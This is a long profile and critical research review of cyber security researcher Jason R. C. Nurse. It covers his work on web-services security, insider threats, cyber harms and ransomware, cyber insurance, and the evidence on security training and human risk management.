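# Jason R. C. Nurse: career and research in cyber security

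## Education, doctoral research and academic posts

Jason R. C. Nurse is a cyber security researcher at the University of Kent. He studies how cyber attacks harm people and organisations, and how people behave towards security. He is a Reader, a senior British academic grade just below professor, often given as "associate professor" for readers abroad. He works in Kent's School of Computing and its Institute of Cyber Security for Society (iCSS). He also directs science and research at CybSafe, a London company that sells software for measuring and changing employees' security behaviour. He is an Associate Fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, which means he is formally affiliated with it as an outside expert, not a member of staff. He is also a visiting fellow in defence and security at Cranfield University.

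The evidence that he still holds these posts in late 2026 is more recent for some than for others. Nurse mentions his Kent and RUSI posts in an interview for *Kent Diamonds*, a University of Kent series marking the university's sixtieth anniversary. The interview is undated, but he refers to eight years of teaching at Kent, where he arrived in 2018, so it probably dates from 2026. The best source for the CybSafe and Cranfield posts is Nurse's own website, which lists them but has no news items later than June 2025.

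### From accounting to security

Nurse earned a first-class BSc in computer science and accounting at the University of the West Indies in 2004, an MSc with distinction in internet computing at Hull in 2006, and a PhD at Warwick in 2010. The years come from *Jason Nurse*, a profile on the public-engagement site I'm Scientist. He told Eleanor Dallaway in *Five Minutes With* that he started work as an auditor and soon decided it was the wrong path. *Jason R.C. Nurse*, an entry on the organisation-chart site The Org, lists a 2004 internship at Ernst & Young in Barbados. This may be the same job, but no stronger source confirms it. He also worked in software and web development.

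A cyber security project during his master's degree led him to choose security for businesses as the subject of his doctorate. He told Dallaway that once he had begun, he noticed that the field favoured technical questions and ignored social ones, and he wanted to help fill the gap. The thesis partly supports this retrospective account. Its first chapter opens with a remark by the security writer Bruce Schneier that anyone who expects technology to solve their security problems understands neither the problems nor the technology. However, the people in the thesis are managers, analysts and lawyers acting for their companies, and Nurse's work did not address the psychology of individual employees until later.

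### The doctoral work

Nurse wrote his thesis, *A Business-Oriented Framework for Enhancing Web Services Security for e-Business*, in Warwick's computer science department. Jane Sinclair supervised it, with Mike Joy as second supervisor. Warwick's repository holds the thesis, dated October 2010.

Web services are programs that one organisation's computers can call over the internet using shared standards. A buyer's stock system can use them to place an order directly with a supplier's sales system. Each company then depends on the other's precautions, but the two have usually drawn up their security policies separately. Nurse and Sinclair found that some existing methods treated technical standards as the whole answer, while others only told a single company how to secure itself. *BOF4WSS* (Nurse and Sinclair, 2009) introduced a method for the partners to follow together, the Business-Oriented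 Framework for enhancing Web Services Security, and *Securing e-Businesses that use Web Services* later set it out at length.

BOF4WSS takes the companies through nine phases. Each company first works out alone what it needs from the link, given its business aims, the law and its own policies. Teams of managers, analysts and security staff then meet to negotiate the differences. In the third phase they record the outcome in a legal contract and in an Interaction Security Strategy, a type of document Nurse and Sinclair devised. The strategy contains security rules for the partnership. It is less rigid than a contract and replaces each company's own policies as the basis for decisions about the link. Using these rules, the companies jointly model the business processes and the security around them, sign a second, more detailed contract, and turn the model into a technical design. They set service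 levels, such as response times, in a further agreement. Each company then builds and tests its own side, and in the last phase teams from all the companies maintain the system as threats and laws change.

Nurse and Sinclair expected trouble in the move from the first phase to the second. With advice from security professionals, they worked through a scenario to see what would go wrong. In the scenario, companies brought their security decisions in incompatible forms, such as a checklist and a diagram, and used the same words to mean different things. The companies seldom explained a decision, so their partners had to ask which law or policy lay behind it. Somebody then had to go through all the documents to find the conflicts.

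Nurse and Sinclair's solution was to have companies start from the same list of risks, even if they treat those risks differently. They analysed how companies make security decisions and used this analysis to develop a shared vocabulary, or ontology. They added a common catalogue of risks and a machine-readable language in which each company records its decisions and its reasons. A prototype, the Security Action Specification and Comparison System (SASaCS), shows the companies' decisions side by side wherever they concern the same risk.

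In *An Evaluation of BOF4WSS and the Security Negotiations Model and Tool* (2010), Nurse and Sinclair give the example of a supplier that decides to reduce three risks with a single measure. The buyer has considered only two of these risks. It plans to reduce one and accept the other because its security budget is small. The software immediately shows that the companies agree on one risk and conflict on another, and that the buyer has overlooked the third. It also displays each company's reasons, so they can begin their meeting by discussing the buyer's budget.

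To test this, Nurse checked whether the tool and its vocabulary could accommodate two established risk assessment methods, EBIOS and CORAS. He then interviewed five security professionals, who had 48 years' experience between them, for about two hours each. All five thought that companies reach better security by working together than by working alone, but three considered that degree of collaboration hard to achieve. One, who had spent 20 years in the field, pointed to the difficulty of combining teams with different systems and cultures. Another doubted that the method would suit markets in which a company builds one solution for many customers and has no reason to negotiate with each. Nurse and Sinclair had meant the framework to create trust between partners, but after the interviews it appeared that partners would need some trust before they would adopt it.

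The Interaction Security Strategy fared better, largely because ordinary contracts, according to the interviewees, mention security only in passing. The software also fared better. One interviewee could think of past projects on which it would have saved months. Another feared that its summaries would hide detail from decision-makers, and several would share information about risks only at a high level or with partners they already trusted. Nurse and Sinclair noticed an inconsistency between their two tests. The compatibility test had shown that laws and obligations sometimes drive a security decision directly, without a risk assessment, but the software could match only decisions that began from a risk.

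The researcher chose five people, who saw a demonstration of the tool but never used it in a negotiation. Their feedback can show that the problem is real and the remedy plausible, but not that companies would agree faster with the tool, let alone be more secure. Nurse and Sinclair said they could draw no general conclusion and planned a case study with real companies next.

### Warwick psychology and the Oxford years

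After his doctorate, Nurse held a research fellowship in Warwick's psychology department. The University of Kent's *Jason Nurse* profile places it before his time at Oxford, but the University of Oxford's *Jason Nurse* profile, from about 2017, lists it in addition to his Oxford role, so the two may have overlapped. The Org also lists a second Warwick fellowship, in e-security, but again there is no better source. It is also unclear when he started at Oxford. The Kent Academic Repository lists work with Sadie Creese and Michael Goldsmith, his main Oxford collaborators, from 2012. Sources give his title in the computer science department as either Research Fellow or Senior Researcher. He also lectured in Oxford's doctoral training centre for cyber security and was a junior research fellow (JR Fellow) of Wolfson College.

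During these years Nurse also worked on how people judge whether to trust online information, as part of a project called TEASE. Warwick led the project, according to the public funder UKRI's grant record, *Trust-Enabling Augmented-reality Support for information Environments (TEASE)*, and the partners were Thales UK and HW Communications (PSCE, 2020). With Creese, Goldsmith, Ioannis Agrafiotis and the psychologist Koen Lamberts, Nurse devised a way to score the trustworthiness of a post or blog entry. In *Two sides of the coin* (2014), Nurse, Agrafiotis and colleagues combined the origin of the information, its quality and the integrity of the systems that carried it with the reader's own preferences. They then considered how to display the result, particularly with radar graphs, which plot each factor along its own spoke. Nurse and Agrafiotis (2015) gave the example of one post reporting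 that two buses have collided on a London street and another, from someone who claims to be there, denying it. A rating beside each post would help a reader choose between them. The aim was to raise readers' confidence only in information that deserved it.

### The 2014 framework for insider attacks

Nurse's best-developed work at Oxford concerned insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors and other trusted parties who have privileged access to an organisation's systems or data. Some insiders do harm on purpose and others by accident, which specialists think is more common. In *Understanding Insider Threat* (2014), Nurse, Buckley and colleagues set out to describe both kinds in one scheme. The team came from Oxford's computer science department and from media and communications at Leicester. The UK's National Cyber Security Programme funded the work in conjunction with the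 government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure.

They began with 80 cases from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, the British centre and news reports. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. They noted recurring themes in each case, proposed links between them and checked each link against the cases and the literature, aiming for at least 70 per cent agreement with the data. They then examined a further 99 cases that the wider project had collected directly. Most of the themes in these were already in the scheme, and the new cases mainly extended the range of values within them, for instance by adding loyalty to family or friends as a trigger.

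The framework has four areas: the catalyst, the actor, the attack and the organisation. The catalyst is an event that may tip someone towards doing harm, such as a dismissal, a divorce or a rumour of lower bonuses; in accidental cases it may be a lack of training. The event, together with the person's personality and history, shapes their psychological state, such as resentment, stress or boredom. That state and their attitude to work contribute to their motive. A deliberate attacker also needs skill and opportunity. The framework also includes behaviour that colleagues might notice or computer logs might record, which it divides into physical behaviour (quarrels, poor work) and cyber behaviour (switching off security software, trying to open files outside one's job). It also covers what kind of insider the person is, their role, and whether they are current, temporary, former or serving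 notice.

The other side of the diagram shows the attack's objective and the steps towards it, each with its own goal. Someone stealing designs might find out who has access to them, recruit that colleague, log in with their password, copy the files and delete the logs. Nurse and colleagues linked the organisation's assets and weaknesses to individual steps rather than to the attack as a whole, so that an investigator can see which weakness the thief exploited at each step.

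One of their worked cases concerns a manager in a tax office who had helped to design its new computer system. She persuaded her superiors to leave her department out of the system, so it continued to keep its records on paper. Over 18 years she issued more than 200 fraudulent cheques with the help of at least nine accomplices. She told colleagues that a family inheritance had paid for her cars and clothes. Eventually a bank teller queried a cheque for more than $400,000. The court ordered her to repay $48 million, plus taxes.

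In the framework, the new computer system is the catalyst. Her history includes drug and alcohol abuse and heavy gambling. The motive is money, some of which she gave to co-workers because she enjoyed being a benefactor. She was skilled at management and at handling people, which is how she won the exemption, and the paper records gave her the opportunity. Nurse and colleagues wrote "No data" where the case file had no information. This layout draws attention to the exemption, which her superiors could have refused, rather than to her character, which they could have done little about.

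The framework can also describe a case without malice. A booking clerk at a British prison pasted the details of more than 1,000 inmates into an email to one inmate's family. The clerk was new, had little training or supervision, and had made the same mistake twice before. Much of the diagram stays blank in this case, but the catalyst points to problems with training and procedures at least as much as to the clerk's carelessness.

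Nurse and colleagues counted how many of the 179 cases supplied each element of the framework. Details of the attack, the organisation and the insider's role were present in over 90 per cent, but personality appeared in 32 per cent, past behaviour in 11 per cent and suspicious computer use in only 8 per cent. Motive appeared in 90 per cent and catalyst in 87 per cent, but these figures include cases in which the researchers inferred the element from the story, and a motive is easy to infer once the crime is known. The diagram also can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack, because every case ended in an incident and there was no comparison group, such as managers who went through a change of computer system without stealing anything. Nurse and colleagues accepted this limit. They offered the framework for understanding past attacks and finding patterns in them, ruled out prediction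 for the time being, and observed that a person may have motive, skill and opportunity and still do nothing.

Nurse and colleagues presented the Oxford framework's simplicity as an advantage over the main alternative, the MERIT models from Carnegie Mellon. MERIT has separate models for sabotage, theft of intellectual property and fraud, which researchers can turn into mathematical simulations if they can quantify factors such as disgruntlement. The Oxford framework has no numbers and covers every kind of attack. To fill in the framework's empty boxes, a company would have to monitor its staff more closely, and Nurse and colleagues warned that employees may resent this and that data protection law restricts it. Kent, his next employer, submitted *Understanding Insider Threat* to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of British university research.

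### Kent

Nurse joined the University of Kent as a Lecturer in Cyber Security. KirCCS, the university's cyber security research centre, announced the appointment on 2 July 2018 in *New Lecturer joins Kent's Cyber Security team*. In an early interview with the university, he described his work on security in the home and workplace, the behaviour of cyber criminals, and how chatbots engage with people.

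The dates of his promotions are uncertain. REPHRAIN's *Jason Nurse* (2023), a project page from October of that year, lists him as an associate professor. This does not show when he became a Reader, because The Org also uses "associate professor" for the lower grade of senior lecturer. Dallaway's interview gives him both titles, and his own website listed him as a Reader by June 2025. The Org also lists his Kent, RUSI and Cranfield posts as having ended before he joined CybSafe, but his website contradicts this.

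Sources also differ on his role in iCSS. Kent's staff profile lists him as its public engagement lead, but the page is partly out of date, because it still includes Enes Altuncu among his doctoral students and Altuncu had finished by February 2025. In the later *Kent Diamonds* interview, Nurse calls himself an operational lead of the institute and the early career research lead for both the institute and his school. Since arriving at Kent, he has led the first cyber security module that undergraduates take. According to the staff profile, he also teaches cryptography, privacy and trust management, and human-computer interaction. It lists him as main or joint supervisor of Sarah Turner and Clare Patterson, and as second supervisor of Altuncu and Nandita Pattnaik. Turner and Pattnaik later wrote with him about ransomware.

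The Cranfield fellowship dates back to at least July 2018, when KirCCS mentioned it in announcing his arrival. The Oxford connection is harder to date. KirCCS described him then as a continuing member of Wolfson College, and an undated King's College London profile, *Jason RC Nurse*, lists him as a research member there. Kent and REPHRAIN list him as a visiting academic at Oxford. By mid-2025 he mentioned neither tie in his own summary of his posts, so both may have lapsed.

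## Cyber harms, ransomware and insurance

Nurse's insider framework covered an attack up to the moment it succeeded. His research on cyber harm examines what happens afterwards to the organisation, its staff and the people who depend on it. He and his co-authors argue that the damage from an attack goes well beyond money and that insurance alone will not make organisations secure.

### The taxonomy of cyber harms

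In *A taxonomy of cyber-harms*, Agrafiotis, Nurse and colleagues (2018) defined cyber harm as damage that arises directly from an attack conducted wholly or partly through digital infrastructure. Nurse was the second of five authors and the only one no longer at Oxford. They were writing for organisations that have to estimate the damage an attack would do in order to decide which defences to buy, and they thought the usual estimates too narrow. Many researchers had measured the damage by the fall in the victim's share price, but such falls tend to be brief and are a poor guide to the cost of repairs or the effects on customers and staff.

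The team began their list with harms that criminologists had identified in white-collar crime and with earlier lists of the effects of cyber attacks. They looked for examples in news reports and two public collections of incidents, one with more than 5,000 cases. They dropped categories without examples and added new ones for harms that didn't fit the existing ones. One researcher sorted the material, and a second sorted it independently as a check. The finished taxonomy has 57 harms in five groups. Nurse called 57 a "base figure" in the University of Kent's *At least 57 negative impacts from cyber-attacks*.

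| Type of harm | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or digital | 15 | Leaked data, unavailable systems, identity theft, bodily injury |
| Economic | 16 | Lost sales, investigation costs, regulatory fines, extortion payments |
| Psychological | 12 | Worry, shame, guilt, loss of self-confidence |
| Reputational | 10 | Media scrutiny, loss of key staff, damaged relations with suppliers |
| Social and societal | 4 | Disruption of daily life, low morale within the organisation |

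The boundaries between the groups are rough. Agrafiotis and colleagues accepted that almost any harm can be expressed in economic terms. They put prosecution under physical or digital harm, and listed a fall in public opinion under both reputational and social harm. The total of 57 therefore means little in itself. The list is more useful as a prompt for companies to consider matters they would not normally treat as business risks, such as how frightened their customers will be. After the 2015 attack on TalkTalk, a British internet provider, customers were upset by the company's response as well as by the attack. Upset customers may leave or warn their friends away.

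One harm can cause another, and the team traced such sequences through four attacks. In November 2014 intruders took more than 30,000 internal documents and 170,000 emails from Sony Pictures, along with employees' social security numbers, medical histories and performance reviews. They also disabled the company's computers, servers and telephones. Both the exposed data and the unavailable systems count as digital harms in the taxonomy. The loss of systems led directly to economic harm, because Sony had to replace many of them.

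The leak harmed Sony's employees and, through them, the company. Employees received emails that threatened their families unless they denounced Sony, and criminals offered their credit card details for sale. Sony provided psychological counselling and set up a hotline for identity fraud. Some employees sued, either because Sony had not told them of the leak or because they feared what others would do with their data. Morale was low, and some key staff left. The press also found discussions of the company's diversity problems in the leaked emails, which brought Sony bad publicity.

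Agrafiotis and colleagues drew a general pattern from the four cases, in which physical or digital harm leads to economic harm and then, if the organisation does not deal with it, to reputational harm. How far the sequence runs depends on how quickly and well people respond. However, the team chose these cases for their detailed public accounts and long-lasting effects. A leak without lasting effects would not have qualified, so the cases cannot show how often leaks lead to this sequence.

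Some of the causal links are also weaker than others. In 2015 hackers exposed 33 million accounts on Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking extramarital affairs, and Toronto police reported two suicides with a potential link to the leak. The team's analysis treated loss of life as a result of the leak. However, the team presented the sequences only as initial indications and expected that talking to organisations that had suffered an attack might change the list.

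### Interviews with ransomware victims

Nurse later took part in a project that did this for ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment. In *Beyond the Bottom Line*, a November 2022 RUSI commentary, he, Jamie MacColl and Pia Hüsch called for a better understanding of what victims go through. Kent and RUSI ran the 12-month project with funding from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the Research Institute in Sociotechnical Cyber Security.

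Nurse had been writing with RUSI researchers since at least 2021 and was a RUSI Associate Fellow by January 2024. MacColl had worked in cyber threat intelligence, and Hüsch had a doctorate in international law. James Sullivan, who founded RUSI's cyber research group, had been an analyst at the National Crime Agency. Gareth Mott moved from Kent to RUSI, and Sarah Turner and Nandita Pattnaik came from Kent.

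The team published its findings on harm twice in 2024. *The Scourge of Ransomware* (MacColl, Hüsch and colleagues, 2024) is a report for policymakers, and *There was a bit of PTSD every time I walked through the office door* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2024) is an article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*. Nurse is fifth of the seven authors on the report and third on the article, for which he is the corresponding author.

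Between November 2022 and March 2023 the team interviewed 42 people. The report lists 20 as victims, from schools, councils, companies and other organisations, and 22 as specialists such as incident responders, lawyers, insurers and police. The article instead lists 18 victims and 24 others. The team also held a workshop before the interviews to help frame the questions and another afterwards to check the findings, which brought the number of participants to 83. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and agreed closely.

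MacColl and colleagues took the five types of harm from the 2018 taxonomy and added three "orders". First-order harms fall on the organisation under attack and its staff. Second-order harms fall on others who depend on that organisation, such as customers, suppliers and patients. Third-order harms are the cumulative effects on society, the economy and national security.

Attacks could severely disrupt the organisations themselves. One victim in education lost access to more than 10,000 computers, and some teachers permanently lost 20 years of teaching materials. A charity had to delay membership renewals worth £3 million by a month. Hiring lawyers, technicians and publicists often cost far more than the ransom demand. Few victims knew the full cost, because they focused on immediate expenses and left out lost productivity and staff turnover. Mott and colleagues mention a separate government-supported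 study in which an IT director raised the estimated cost of one attack from £200,000 to £300,000 after using a costing toolkit.

The main harm to staff was psychological, and interviewees repeatedly complained that others overlooked it. IT teams suffered most. They understood how serious the situation was and felt responsible for the systems, and some blamed themselves for not pressing harder about weaknesses they had known about. One engineering company brought in a support team for post-traumatic stress. The article's title comes from a victim at a consultancy, who used "PTSD" in its everyday sense and also indicated that the attack had brought them close to suicide.

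Another victim had a heart attack and named the stress of managing the incident as a key factor. A police interviewee knew of an IT worker who had taken their own life after an attack. In these most serious cases, the evidence for the cause is the belief of the victim or of someone who knew of the case. Lost sleep and exhaustion were far more common.

The interviews gave less support to victims' fears about their reputations. One professional services firm found its clients quite sympathetic. The attack damaged its reputation more among its employees, some of whom left. The risk to reputation is greater for organisations that hold very sensitive data or need to operate without interruption. An incident responder recalled a fertility clinic that closed after an attack interrupted its business and ruined its reputation.

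MacColl and colleagues also found no evidence that ransomware groups systematically use stolen personal data for fraud, because extortion pays better. This qualifies the earlier taxonomy, in which identity theft is a typical consequence of a leak. It also weakens one reason for paying a ransom, which is to get the stolen data deleted. But employees of an attacked organisation may never hear that a former customer has lost money, so the finding is stronger evidence of how ransomware groups make money than of whether people whose data has leaked are safe from fraud.

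The team concluded that people outside the organisation suffered more when an attack locked systems than when it leaked data. Attacks on hospitals and councils can delay operations, benefit payments and house sales, and so do most harm to people who are already vulnerable. By the time of the report, Hackney Council in London had spent £12.2 million recovering from a 2020 attack, after nearly a decade of deep budget cuts. The team relied more on specialists and published accounts for these wider effects, because most victims in its study came from organisations that criminals had attacked directly.

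The evidence was thinnest for the effects on society as a whole. A survey after an attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf found that local people's trust in the government had fallen, but MacColl and colleagues saw little sign that ransomware had reduced such trust in Britain.

The interviews are good evidence of the range of harms that ransomware can cause but, given the sample, they cannot show how common each one is. The team found its first interviewees through its own contacts and then asked them to suggest others. Everyone who took part was willing to talk about the attack, public bodies outnumbered private companies, and very few small businesses were included. None of the victims' organisations had closed, and the incident responders could remember hardly any that had. However, the report notes that businesses that cannot afford professional help do not come to responders' attention.

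### Preparation, leadership and communication

The team also wanted to know why some victims fared better than others. Mott and colleagues identified three important factors that an organisation can at least partly control: how well it has prepared, how its leaders behave and how it communicates during the crisis. Luck also plays a part, and RUSI's *Your Data is Stolen and Encrypted*, a companion paper of July 2024, mentions timing. An attack at the start of the school year, for example, hits an organisation already under strain.

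Several interviews show how an organisation can make its own situation worse. A manufacturer forbade its staff to speak openly about the attack. Customers suspected that one employee was withholding information and began to lose trust. In another case, the attackers had used an employee's account. The employee was not at fault, but colleagues mentioned their name so often during the response that the employee left. Elsewhere, an in-house IT team felt challenged by outside technicians, and the two groups duplicated work.

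A study by Leah Zhang-Kennedy and colleagues, which Mott and colleagues review, provides independent evidence that communication with victims matters. After a 2016 attack on a large American university, the researchers surveyed 150 students and staff and interviewed 30. Many were frustrated, angry or worried, including some who had lost no data, and feeling that the university was telling them too little made this worse.

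Nurse had already worked on this problem with Richard Knight. Their *A Framework for Effective Corporate Communication after Cyber Security Incidents* (2020) gives organisations guidance on planning ahead, deciding what to say and changing the message as the situation develops. It covers communication with staff as well as the public. MacColl and colleagues cite it when they discuss how open a victim should be, which their interviewees saw as a matter of balance.

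In his interview with the University of Kent, Nurse said that government bodies from Scotland to New Zealand had recommended the framework and that universities and local governments had adapted it, but he did not name them. He said he wanted people to feel less anxious and better informed after an attack. Wide adoption would show that organisations find the guidance useful, but finding out whether it achieves that aim would require comparing organisations that had followed it with others that had not.

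### What insurance can and cannot do

Cyber insurance covers some of the losses and response costs of an attack. Nurse has published on it since at least 2020, when he and his Oxford colleagues studied how insurers assess applicants and handle claims. The Kent Academic Repository lists two later RUSI reports: *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), with MacColl and Sullivan, and *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023), for which Mott, Turner, Edward Cartwright and Anna Cartwright joined them. The same seven wrote *How Cyber-Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (2023), with Anna Cartwright as first author.

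In the ransomware interviews, an executive of a very small company told MacColl and colleagues that without insurance the company would have gone bankrupt and the executive would have lost their house. Victims could often renew their policies after an attack, though at a higher price. But insurers typically did not pay for staff counselling, and did not cover rebuilding systems to a better standard than before. A payment also cannot undo much of the harm in the 2018 taxonomy, such as guilt, low morale or the loss of a colleague.

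Insurance may even help to hide such harm, because victims adding up their losses concentrated on costs they could recover from an insurer. An organisation that judges the damage from an attack by the size of its insurance claim will underestimate it, and may then spend too little on preventing the next attack.

Whether insurers raise security standards is disputed. In principle they can, by refusing cover or charging more until an applicant improves its defences. In 2024, Rodney Adriko and Nurse examined the question by studying insurers' application forms. The forms show which precautions an insurer asks about, but not whether an applicant has them or keeps them up once the policy is in force. In the ransomware interviews, the attack itself often prompted an organisation to spend more on security. One victim in education said the money they spent on recovery was money they should have spent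 a year earlier.

The other dispute is whether insurance encourages victims to pay ransoms. Insurance can make paying cheaper by reimbursing the ransom, but it can also make refusing cheaper by covering lost income and the restoration of systems. The effect therefore depends on the policy's terms and on the attack, for instance on whether the victim still has working backups.

Victims also have reasons to pay that are unrelated to insurance. One education provider thought paying was unethical but did so because its students would otherwise have faced delays. Others fear for their reputation or hope that the criminals will delete stolen data. To isolate the effect of insurance, researchers would need to compare insured and uninsured victims of similar attacks, but the team had designed its interviews to explore harm.

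Nurse returned to the subject in February 2025 with an article titled "Cyber insurance is no silver bullet for cybersecurity" in the online publication Binding Hook.

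## Security behaviour and the work at CybSafe

Nurse told Dallaway that the biggest misconception in cyber security is that people are the "weakest link". Employers often train staff to prevent attacks, and may blame the person who clicked when one succeeds. Nurse rejects that blame. He holds businesses responsible for giving employees the knowledge, motivation and surroundings they need to act securely, and for choosing tools that make the secure choice easy. His example was single sign-on, which lets an employee reach many systems with one login.

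In Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews* in 2025, Nurse attributed many user mistakes to design. If a product is too awkward, employees work around it, for example by keeping work files in a personal cloud account, and the extra security is lost. He wants developers to involve users throughout development and to balance security against functionality and usability. He also said that he hardly ever hears experts blame users any more. However, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported in a review of training research that the security industry still tells organisations that people are their weakest link and offers training as the answer.

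### Why awareness campaigns fail

In *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns*, Bada, Sasse and Nurse (2019) asked why campaigns that tell people how to stay safe online rarely change what they do. They wrote the paper in 2015, when Maria Bada and Nurse were at Oxford and Angela Sasse was at University College London; 2019 is the date of the online version. Drawing on psychology, they argued that information alone is not enough, because people follow advice only if they accept that it concerns them, understand what to do, and are willing to do it despite everything else that demands their attention.

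Much of the information is also hard to use. People may give up on security altogether when warnings are ambiguous and advice is complicated. Frightening them can make this worse, especially if they don't believe they can do anything about the threat. They may also find an image meant to frighten them, such as a photograph of a hacker, funny. Even willing people tire of constant vigilance when security keeps interrupting their tasks. People who give the right answers in an awareness quiz do not necessarily act on them.

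Bada and colleagues put only part of the blame on the campaigns, and named poorly designed systems and policies as one of the main reasons people behave insecurely. Official websites kept repeating advice such as "use strong passwords", which left users to do work that service providers and software makers should do. The researchers recommended that campaigns be professionally prepared, give specific advice that people can follow, and keep providing feedback while people form new habits. They also advised campaigners to avoid using fear and to take account of local culture.

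The evidence for this was a review of existing research and a short comparison of four campaigns, two British and two African, based mainly on their slogans. Get Safe Online addressed the individual, while Parents' Corner, one of the African campaigns, used the message that friends must protect friends, which the team took as a sign of a more collectivist culture. A few slogans are weak evidence about culture, particularly that of a whole continent. The team also did not measure whether any of the four campaigns had changed behaviour, so it had not itself observed the failure it was explaining.

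They also quoted a line from the British Cyber Streetwise campaign as an example of a positive message, without objecting that it called "you and me" the weakest links in the security chain. Nurse's dislike of the phrase seems to have hardened later.

### Tests of security training

Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) later combined the results of 69 studies of security training. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The effect on behaviour itself was about a third of that, and the margin of error included zero.

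Large workplace trials of phishing training have found small benefits or none. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of simulated phishing, in which employers send fake scam emails to test their staff. The health system randomly assigned each employee to see one of four kinds of training page after clicking or, as a control, only an error message.

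Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made a much larger difference, as about 2 per cent of people fell for a message about an Outlook password and about 30 per cent for one about holiday policy. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who had just taken the health system's required annual security course did no better than those who were overdue for it.

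Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that neither lectures alone nor lectures with interactive exercises had a significant effect among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. The training was compulsory, so employees could not close the page. However, the untrained group had only 462 people and each participant received only one test email, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit.

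Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. During 2024 they sent more than 13,000 test emails to about 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The emails' success rate halved within six months. But the company trained everyone, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Success rates for individual emails also ranged from zero to 36 per cent, so a run of emails that were easier to spot could explain part of the fall.

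In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied why some people repeatedly click on test emails. They analysed 17 campaigns that a large research university ran between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 staff. Staff who clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people, which might include technical knowledge or a high-pressure job. But they estimate that the click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The upper figure would account for more than half of the 11-point gap between the two groups.

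Training pages that used emotional framing or urged people to report suspicious messages largely removed the effect, while those that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse.

More than half of the employees in the San Diego trial clicked on at least one email in eight months, so the problem was not confined to a careless few. If some employees are reliably more susceptible, an employer has good reason to identify and help them, but could easily go on to call them weak links.

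Nurse calls good training "the bare minimum". He told Dallaway that most people don't need or want more of it, and that they need support at the right time, including nudges (brief reminders). This view has some independent support. According to Cybersecurity Dive, researchers at ETH Zurich found in 2024 that regular reminders about phishing did more than the content of the training modules.

### Capability, opportunity and motivation

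Nurse recommends using COM-B, a model from health psychology, to work out what support people need. In this model, behaviour (B) depends on capability (C), opportunity (O) and motivation (M). He explained to Dallaway that people must feel able to do something, their environment must let them, and they must want to do it more than the alternatives.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA), for example, requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. An employee may not have turned it on because she doesn't know how. This is a lack of capability, which a short demonstration would solve. She may know how but have no phone to receive the code. This is a lack of opportunity, and her employer could give her a small hardware key instead. Or she may have everything she needs but think the extra step is a nuisance for an account nobody would want to break into. Her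 employer then has to change her motivation, by explaining why the account matters or making the step quicker.

A course on how to use MFA would help only in the first case. Making MFA compulsory for every account would rely less on individual motivation, but it would still lock out the employee without a phone. COM-B is useful as a checklist of possible causes, but the employer still has to find out which one applies and then check whether removing it made a difference.

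### The post at CybSafe

Before he worked at CybSafe, Nurse was a member of its Research Advisory Group, according to The Org, which lists him in that role while he was an assistant professor at Kent. He was a senior lecturer by 26 October 2022, when the University of Kent's *Dr. Jason Nurse joins CybSafe to lead Science and Research team* (2022) announced his appointment. As director of science and research, he leads a team of behavioural scientists and researchers responsible for grounding the company's product in scientific evidence. He also hosts its IMPACT conferences. CybSafe still listed him as director when it published Dobrontei's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026-2027* (2026) on 22 October 2026.

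He has argued for closer links between universities and business. In an interview with Silicon Republic, he said he wished he could read more of each year's new research and turn it into commercial products. He said academic work could have impressive uses in industry, but "connecting the two worlds is something the industry as a whole tends to neglect". He also complained that many organisations train staff mainly to protect themselves from liability. When he joined CybSafe, he praised it as one of the few security companies to build products on scientific research.

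His post at CybSafe also gives him a commercial interest in what replaces conventional training, because the company sells software for human risk management, one of the possible replacements.

### Human risk management

Human risk management means measuring what employees do and trying to change particular behaviours. A conventional programme might give everyone the same annual course and record who passed. An employer using human risk management might notice that one department often sends confidential files to outside addresses, and show a warning whenever someone there is about to do so. It might also discover that the approved file-sharing system is too slow, and replace it.

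In *From Security Awareness and Training to Human Risk Management in Cybersecurity* (2024), published in June 2025, Nurse, Milward and Alashe examined human risk management. They criticised conventional training for neglecting personal and cultural circumstances, putting compliance before behaviour, and lacking proof that it works in the long term. They then interviewed 20 practitioners, including heads of security and specialists in training and human risk.

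The interviewees disagreed about what human risk management was. Interpretations ranged from a new name for awareness training to a new approach built around people, data and the whole system in which they work. Nurse and colleagues proposed their own vision of what human risk management should become and listed questions for further research. *Dr Jason Nurse*, a page from IMPACT's conference programme, describes a talk in which he favoured automated prompts at the moment of risk. It also mentions two barriers, the resources the approach requires and the complexity of the data.

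Twenty interviews can show that practitioners mean different things by the term, but they cannot show that companies that adopt the approach suffer fewer attacks. The trials that found little benefit in training did not test the approach either. Employers also have to monitor staff to measure their behaviour, and Nurse's Oxford team warned in 2014 that employees may resent being monitored.

The third author, Oz Alashe, is CybSafe's founder and chief executive. The company's marketing makes stronger claims than the research. CybSafe's *Human risk management* (2025) says that awareness was never really the answer, and *Rebooting risk* advertises the company's "evidence-based blueprint". CybSafe also runs the IMPACT conference, whose page lists Nurse's university and RUSI posts but not his job at CybSafe.

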